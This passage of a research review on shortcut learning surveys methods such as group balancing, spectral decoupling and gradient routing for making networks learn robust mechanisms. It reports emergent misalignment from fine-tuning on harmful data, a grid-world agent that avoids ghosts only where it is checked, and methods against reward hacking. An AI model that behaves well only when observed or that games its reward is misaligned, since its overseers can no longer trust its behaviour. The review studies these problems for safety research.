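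The force on a planet also depends on its mass, which is nearly impossible to infer from the planet's path because it hardly affects the path. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions still implied a wrong law. These checks make missing information a less likely explanation, but they don't establish what the model had learned instead. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

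Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have failed to use Newton's law here even if it can apply the law when the forces are labelled. The test also covered only five solar systems.

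### When the broad solution wins

In the arithmetic and orbit studies, models learned something narrower than the general rule researchers had in mind. Models fine-tuned on harmful examples can instead learn something broader than the examples they were trained on. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained to be safe, then fine-tuned on insecure code, could give harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Later work produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, with risky financial advice and bad medical advice.

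The fine-tuning data are ambiguous in the same way as the red squares and blue triangles. If every example is a question about money with a risky answer, a model could learn to give bad advice about money or to give bad advice in general. Both fit the examples, so telling them apart takes a diagnostic input, such as a question about another subject. Models usually learn the general solution, at least in part.

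Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions using measures of efficiency and stability. They showed that the general solution is much easier to reach, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Efficiency has also been used to explain grokking, and stability is related to the local learning coefficient. If the same principles apply here, training favours the more efficient solution, and the task determines whether that is the narrow or the general one.

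What the model learned earlier probably affects how hard each solution is to learn. The model may have already learned a general tendency towards harmful answers from its original training text, while a narrow solution also has to link that tendency to one subject. In an earlier paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training just nine very simple additions to its weights. They also found that differently fine-tuned models ended up with similar internal representations of misalignment, as one would expect if fine-tuning strengthened something the model already had.

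### Searching for a better-behaved solution

If a narrow solution exists at the same training loss, a different path through training might reach it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for such a path by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for changing the learning rate. Other language models scored its answers from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and harmlessness.

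The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score than the other. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the largest score advantage in such a pair was 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness. On 200 everyday questions, it was about 4 points. It reached 16 to 17 points on the original 24 questions, but the researchers attribute this to the small number of questions, because in the other sets the gap shrank steadily as they added more. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

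This is evidence that the choice of schedule matters little, but it doesn't rule out a narrow solution. Many of the schedules produced very similar training curves, and all used the same model, data and fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the runs may all have reached the same solution. In the sorting networks, by contrast, a small change in the starting weights was enough to change the mechanism.

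Their other measurements suggest why the bad behaviour spreads. The more a test question's internal representation overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training questions explained only 26%. How far a learned behaviour spreads may therefore depend on which questions the model already represents as similar. If so, fine-tuning examples that show where the behaviour should stop could favour a narrower solution, and some methods for preventing unwanted generalisation rely on this.

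Some of the effect may not come from learning a general rule. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Those answers weren't chosen for being harmful, so part of the damage may come from the model losing its earlier safety training. Consistent with this, fine-tuned models kept some of the pretrained model's pattern of better and worse answers, with an average correlation of about 0.3 across questions.

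### What the small tasks had that these lack

In these cases, as in the small tasks, more than one mechanism could produce the outputs that training rewards. But a clear test of the four views also needs a known robust mechanism, an alternative with equal training loss, and a way to tell which of the two the model uses.

| | Known robust mechanism | Equal training loss | Mechanism identified |
|---|---|---|---|
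| Arithmetic | Yes | Unlikely, given the errors | Partly |
| Orbits | Newton's laws, though Kepler's rules would be enough | Possible | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Depends on the behaviour wanted | Not shown in the schedule experiments | Partly |

The missing loss comparison is the most serious gap in the evidence on arithmetic. Without it, we can't tell whether a model uses an approximate method because training favours that method, because the model can't run the exact method in the layers it has, or because a small improvement in arithmetic would barely lower the loss on a training set that is mostly other text. Only the first explanation would match the preference seen in networks that rely on colour when shape is equally predictive.

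Emergent misalignment comes closer, because fine-tuning sets a single, well-defined task and diagnostic questions are easy to write. But it is hard to decide which solution counts as robust. A developer who wants bad advice only about money would call the general solution a failure, while a researcher who wants a model to apply the same rule in every subject would call it a success.

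## Which changes to training favour the robust mechanism?

Each explanation of shortcut learning suggests a way to prevent it. If learning a fast feature removes the errors that would have led the network to learn slower ones, researchers can change training so that some of those errors remain. If the loss rewards large margins, they can use one that doesn't. If many solutions fit but training keeps finding the same one, they can train networks to differ from one another, or train many and keep the best. The oldest and most common approach is to change the data.

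### Adding counterexamples

Once the training data include a counterexample, such as a red triangle labelled B, colour alone no longer fits them. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training images are counterexamples, a network that uses only colour can't get its average loss below

$$-\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

The lowest loss a network can reach using only the shortcut is zero when there are no counterexamples and 0.056 when 1% of the images are counterexamples. A network that uses shape can still bring its loss close to zero in both cases.

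The accounts based on simplicity, learning order and margins all predict that counterexamples help, so we can't determine which account is right by observing that they do.

A network can also use colour for the ordinary images and memorise the rest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this with training sets in which very few images broke the pattern. In one task, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the 800 training images, leaving 16 exceptions, eight for each label. The network classified all 16 correctly in training, but its accuracy on the worst group of new images was 1.8%. In seven of the study's nine datasets, the network fitted all the training images, but its worst-group accuracy on new images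 ranged from 1% to 42%.

### Balancing the groups

Balancing gives every group, such as the red triangles, equal weight, so the exceptions count for more. A colour rule is then right only half the time, and the lowest loss it can reach rises from 0.056 to 0.69. Researchers can balance groups by discarding images from the larger ones or by sampling the smaller ones more often.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared discarding data with more elaborate methods and found that it worked well. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so discarding images until the groups are equal in size leaves 224 of the original 4,795. Networks trained on those 224 reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training on the full set. As in the last-layer experiments, the networks had already learned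 about birds from ImageNet, which probably helps to explain why so few images were enough.

One of the elaborate methods was group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which dates from 2019. Its objective is

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In practice, training gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups with higher losses.

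Another was Just Train Twice, from 2021, which doesn't need group labels during training. It trains a network briefly, collects the training examples that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear several times. The first network's errors are useful only if it has learned the shortcut and little else, so the method depends on networks learning the shortcut first.

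The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. All the methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate and when to stop training. The last two columns show the results when Idrissi and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and by average accuracy, which doesn't.

| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
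|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding to balance groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and discarding examples scored 68.9%. On the other three tasks, discarding examples was slightly better on average and took about a seventh of the time. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without group labels for validation, ordinary training lost 15.6 points and Just Train Twice lost almost 20.

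Puli and colleagues found the same weakness in Just Train Twice, a method meant for unknown shortcuts. On CelebA, it scored 75.2% with group labels for validation, but without them it did worse than ordinary training.

Group DRO remains a standard baseline, for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Its main weakness is that once a network has memorised the exceptions, every group has a loss near zero, so there is no worst group left to favour. The usual precautions are strong weight decay and early stopping. In Delzer and Bender's tests, where most of the small groups had only eight training images, group DRO raised the mean accuracy across groups by an average of 6.6 points. They applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, which may have made improvement harder.

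### Why discarding and reweighting differ

With infinite data, discarding images from large groups would lead to the same solution as reweighting by drawing more often from small groups. With finite data, the solutions can differ, because only discarding reduces the number of images the network must classify with a margin. On the margin account, a reweighted network should therefore return to the shortcut if it is trained long enough.

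Idrissi and colleagues saw this drift in a linear classifier with one shortcut feature, one robust feature and 1,200 noise features. Both kinds of balancing led the classifier to use the robust feature, but with reweighting it got worse on the smallest groups as training went on, so training had to be stopped at the right time.

The same thing happens in large pretrained networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced classes instead of groups, which needs no information about the shortcut. They either drew rare classes more often or multiplied their loss. With both methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting, since the network trains on each of the few blond men in CelebA far more often than on anyone else.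 This fits the margin account, although they didn't measure margins.

Discarding examples from the larger class avoids that collapse, but it can shrink a rare group that belongs to that class. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are one such group. Balancing the classes cuts it from 184 images to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men, and blond people are by far the smaller class, so balancing keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding only some of the larger class and reweighting the rest.

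Group labels are also harder to use when there are more shortcuts. With two classes and $k$ yes-or-no shortcuts there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, so three shortcuts make 16. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this objection and adds that a handful of images can't represent the variety within a group, however much weight they get.

### Comparing environments

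Sometimes researchers don't know which examples are exceptions but do know that the data came from different places. In a version of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A quarter of the labels are random errors, so the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both. Colour is the better predictor in training, but only the digit is equally accurate in both environments. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation reward a network for relying on features that predict equally well across environments.

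In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time. *Gradient Starvation* reports an accuracy of 23.7% for ordinary training, 67.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 68.7% for risk extrapolation. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose every method's settings using the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation fail if the shortcut is equally reliable in every training environment, since nothing then distinguishes it from the robust feature.

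### Penalising large outputs

Spectral decoupling, which the same paper introduced, reached 68.4% on this task without knowing which environment an image came from. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. With two labels, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is

$$\ell_{\text{SD}} = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under the ordinary loss, a larger margin is always better. Here each example has a best margin, about 3.36 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, and going past it raises the loss.

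The argument that this counters gradient starvation follows $\alpha_i$, which measures how hard example $i$ pulls on the weights. With weight decay, each $\alpha_i$ depends on the pulls of other examples and on the strengths of the features they share, which is how a strong feature can weaken the network's response to another. With the output penalty, the feature strengths cancel and leave

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

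where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Nothing in this equation refers to any other example or to the strength of any feature. The derivation assumes a network wide enough to behave like a linear model.

Treating examples independently doesn't guarantee that the network uses every feature. In the earlier linear example, where the colour input is ten times as large as the shape input, the penalty stops the margin at 3.36, but colour still contributes 100 times as much to it as shape does. If a single red triangle labelled B is added, the penalised loss is lowest when every image has a margin of 3.36, which requires a weight of zero on colour and 3.36 on shape. In a linear network, then, the penalty needs exceptions to work, but one can be enough. The penalty worked on the interlocking crescents without any exceptions, probably because a boundary based on horizontal position alone gave some points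 much larger outputs than others.

The penalty doesn't remove the shortcut either. When the researchers erased the digits from the Coloured MNIST test images and left only the reversed colours, the network trained with spectral decoupling classified 9.4% of them correctly, the same as the ordinary network, so both had learned colour. But the ordinary network's predictions from colour were completely confident, while the other network's were uncertain enough for the digit to outweigh the colour when both were present.

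On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The improvement looks larger than it is, because Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% by carefully tuning ordinary training. The CelebA version of the penalty also had four extra settings. The fairest test is probably by Puli and colleagues, who tuned both methods without group labels and found that spectral decoupling still beat ordinary training by about 13 points.

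### Training networks to disagree

If training nearly always finds the same solution among many that fit, another option is to train several networks and penalise them for agreeing on unlabelled examples. If the labelled examples are red squares and blue triangles, networks that use colour and networks that use shape can both classify them correctly, but they will disagree on a red triangle. Penalising agreement on unlabelled red triangles therefore favours solutions in which some networks use shape instead of colour.

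The training data contain no red triangles, so they have to come from elsewhere. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, generated images with missing cue combinations using a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise. They trained it on data in which all the cues agreed. Early in training it produced poor images, and late in training it reproduced the combinations it had seen. In between, it produced recognisable images with new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in the data.

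They then trained 100 copies of ResNet-18 together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{agreement}}$$

where the first term uses the real images and the second uses 3,000 generated ones. They tried five ways of measuring agreement. One of them rewards each network for the distance between its output and the average output of all the networks.

| | Ordinary ensemble | Generated images | Real images with new combinations |
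|---|---|---|---|
| Networks relying mainly on colour | 100% | 89% to 96% | 84% to 99% |
| Accuracy on data like the training data | 100% | 76% to 92% | 73% to 87% |

The ranges cover the five measures. Diversification removed dependence on the shortcut in at most 11 networks in 100 here, although Scimeca and colleagues describe it as sufficient to do so. It also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. On photographs of faces, where the shortcut was ethnicity, up to 23% of the networks switched to another cue. Generated images worked nearly as well as real ones. This is the more useful finding because it suggests that the weak point is the disagreement objective, not the images.

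Even with a successful ensemble, someone has to label a few of the images on which the networks disagree to find out which network is right.

### Asking someone to label generated images

Delzer and Bender tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which builds this labelling into training. A generative model alters each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher who doesn't rely on the shortcut then decides whether the correct label really changed. Suppose the classifier relies on colour, and its answer switches from A to B when a red square turns blue. The teacher answers that the image still shows a square, so the blue square joins the training data with the label A. Nobody has to suspect colour beforehand, because the classifier's mistakes on the altered images reveal it.

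The table shows how much each method raised the average accuracy across groups, averaged here over the nine datasets.

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 4.2 points |
| Group DRO | 6.6 points |
| Removing the shortcut's direction | 10.6 points |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction | 14.3 points |
| Generated counterexamples | 19.4 points |

Generated counterexamples did best on six of the nine datasets. On the brightness task, they raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. An earlier study found that they can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. Most other methods can't be used in that case.

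Much of this advantage comes from the teacher, which supplies information the other methods don't get. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The method also failed on one set of tissue images, where the shortcut was a colour tint that differed between hospitals. Average accuracy across groups stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison also put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, because it had only 32 training images on most of the datasets.

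### Controlling what each example can change

The methods so far change what a network is rewarded for. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, changes which weights an example is allowed to update. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i M_i \odot \nabla_w \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $M_i$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight that the example may change and a 0 for each weight it may not ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). Examples of unwanted behaviour update only one region of the network, which researchers delete after training.

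One of their experiments involves a choice much like that between a shortcut and a robust mechanism. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. The researchers want it to reach the diamond, but they can check which one it reached only on some squares, and the agent can see which squares those are. The obvious reward is −1 for reaching a ghost on a square they can check and +1 for reaching anything else. Agents trained with this reward learned to avoid ghosts on those squares and to go to nearby ghosts on the others.

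Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two subnetworks, one for each destination. When they could check where the agent ended up, they updated only the subnetwork for that destination. In all other episodes, they updated the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond subnetwork. With checks on 5% of squares, this subnetwork did about as well as agents trained by other methods with checks on six times as many squares. It did fairly well even with checks on 1%.

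The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that the labelled episodes create a ghost-seeking region, which then also handles unlabelled episodes in which the agent goes to a ghost. This leaves little error from which the rest of the network could learn to seek ghosts. This deliberate use of gradient starvation is some of the best evidence that what a network learns first can keep another mechanism from forming.

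Later work has mostly tested gradient routing as a way to remove knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version of the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For a given level of general ability, it removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the biology articles, but used about 6% more computing. Retraining the model to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. In smaller models trained on two languages, the advantage over filtering appeared when some of the data to be removed were unlabelled.

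It is less clear that routing would help with red squares and blue triangles. Starvation could prevent the rest of the network from learning shape, because a colour region that labels every image correctly leaves no error to learn from. Deleting that region might then leave a network that cannot classify the images. Shilov and colleagues switch the region off for some examples during training so that the rest has to classify them without it, but on these images the rest could simply learn colour again. Routing needs examples that show one behaviour without the other. Cloud and colleagues also report that results depend heavily on which data they route and where, and that their grid experiment is simple and narrow.

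### Removing a direction during training

Researchers can also take the shortcut out of the network's internal values. If a unit vector $v$ points in the direction that encodes colour, they replace the internal values $h$ with

$$h - \big(v^\top (h - z)\big)\,v$$

where $z$ is a fixed reference point, so that every image has the same value along $v$. Later layers can't tell red from blue along that direction, and further training has to use something else. Concept ablation fine-tuning applies this idea to language models by removing chosen directions throughout fine-tuning, so that the model can't come to rely on them.

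In Delzer and Bender's comparison, removing a direction and then fine-tuning raised average accuracy across groups on all nine datasets, making it the most consistent of the three methods that started from an analysis of the network. But it sometimes helped the worst group only a little. On one dataset of faces, where the shortcut was a watermark, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to just 14.3%. Penalising the network for sensitivity to the watermark's direction, without removing that direction, raised worst-group accuracy to 65.4%.

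To find the shortcut's direction, researchers need examples with and without the shortcut, so they have to know what it is. Removing the direction can also remove useful information. If the directions for colour and shape have a cosine of 0.6, removing colour shortens the shape direction to 80% of its original length. A network may also encode colour in several directions, in which case removing one isn't enough.

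Researchers are now trying related methods against reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the main directions of weight change drift much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones, and it restricts updates to directions taken from a clean run. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead steers training towards flat regions of the loss landscape, on the theory that the reward is more accurate there. The first method requires a clean run, and the second relies on flatness going with the intended behaviour, even though a shortcut can be the flatter solution.

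### Training many networks and keeping one

If starting weights determine which mechanism a network learns, researchers can train several networks without changing the training method and keep one that learned the robust mechanism. In the sorting experiments, 26% of networks became two-stage at one setting, so ten runs at that setting would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and researchers could identify it by testing the networks on a few long lists. This wouldn't have helped with Scimeca and colleagues' ordinary ensemble, because all 100 networks relied on colour.

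Choosing between trained networks also requires a way to tell which ones use the robust feature. Ordinary validation accuracy can help if the validation data contain examples where the shortcut fails, since a network that uses the robust feature gets more of them right, but there may be very few such examples. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, most of the small groups had only two validation images, so a network could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on such a group, and one image in it changed the average across four groups by 12.5 points.

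An attractive alternative is to look at the trained network itself and pick the one in the flattest part of the loss landscape. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested this in September on problems in chemistry and biology where the final data differed from the training data. For each problem they trained sets of 48 networks with different settings and ranked them by several measures, including a new one based on how active the neurons are:

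$$P = \max_{B}\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\|A_{\ell,B}\|^2}{|B|\,w_\ell}$$

Here $A_{\ell,B}$ contains the activations of layer $\ell$ on a batch $B$ of training examples, $w_\ell$ is the layer's width and $L$ is the number of layers. A low value is supposed to indicate a flat solution. On most of the problems, networks with low values had a smaller gap between training error and error on the new data.

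In predicting the fitness of variants of the enzyme amylase, choosing networks by $P$ gave a lower error than choosing by validation in all 20 repetitions. But the typical network chosen by $P$ had 99.8% of its neurons permanently inactive and gave almost the same answer to every input. Inactive neurons bring $P$ close to zero, which counts as an excellent score even if the network has learned nothing. The network's error was low only because the new variants were so different that hardly any network beat a constant guess. Once the researchers excluded such collapsed networks, the advantage of choosing by $P$ was no longer statistically significant.

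The measure didn't collapse like this on the other problems, but it didn't help on a second protein problem, where help was most needed. Validation error there barely predicted which networks would do well on the new data, and adding $P$ to it made the choices significantly worse. Among networks of the same architecture, the ones in sharper regions did better on that problem. These were small networks, and none of the problems was designed around a shortcut. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a network by flatness alone, even if flatness helps to explain which solution training finds.

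### When nobody knows the shortcut

| Change to training | Explanation it mainly tests | What researchers need | Known failure | Works for an unknown shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing, group DRO | Order of learning, margins | Group labels | Network memorises the exceptions | No |
| Just Train Twice | Order of learning | Group labels for validation | Can do worse than ordinary training | Not reliably |
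| Varied environments | None in particular | Environments where the shortcut's reliability differs | Shortcut equally reliable everywhere | Yes, if it varies |
| Spectral decoupling | Order of learning, margins | Usually some exceptions | Network still learns the shortcut | Partly |
| Training for disagreement | Simplicity | Unlabelled images with new combinations | Most networks keep the shortcut | Partly |
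| Generated counterexamples | None in particular | A reliable teacher | No gain on one set of tissue images | Yes |
| Gradient routing | Order of learning | Labels for some unwanted examples | Sensitive to what is routed where | No |
| Removing a direction | None in particular | Examples with and without the shortcut | Removes useful information too | No |
| Choosing among networks | Starting conditions | Diagnostic inputs | All the networks use the shortcut | Only with diagnostic inputs |

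Some methods require group labels, so researchers have tried to work out the groups automatically. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) builds a balanced set from the examples with the highest and lowest losses, assuming that exceptions to the shortcut tend to have high losses. Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps of the image regions each network relied on, but the clusters weren't good enough to use for four of their nine datasets.

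If the shortcut is unknown but has some exceptions in the labelled data, spectral decoupling and the other margin-control losses are the easiest methods to try, because they take no longer than ordinary training and improved worst-group accuracy without group labels. Generated counterexamples have given larger gains where someone can reliably label the altered images. If the shortcut has no exceptions in any labelled data, validation accuracy can't distinguish a network that uses it from one that doesn't, so someone has to label new examples for which the shortcut and the robust mechanism would give different answers, such as a red triangle.
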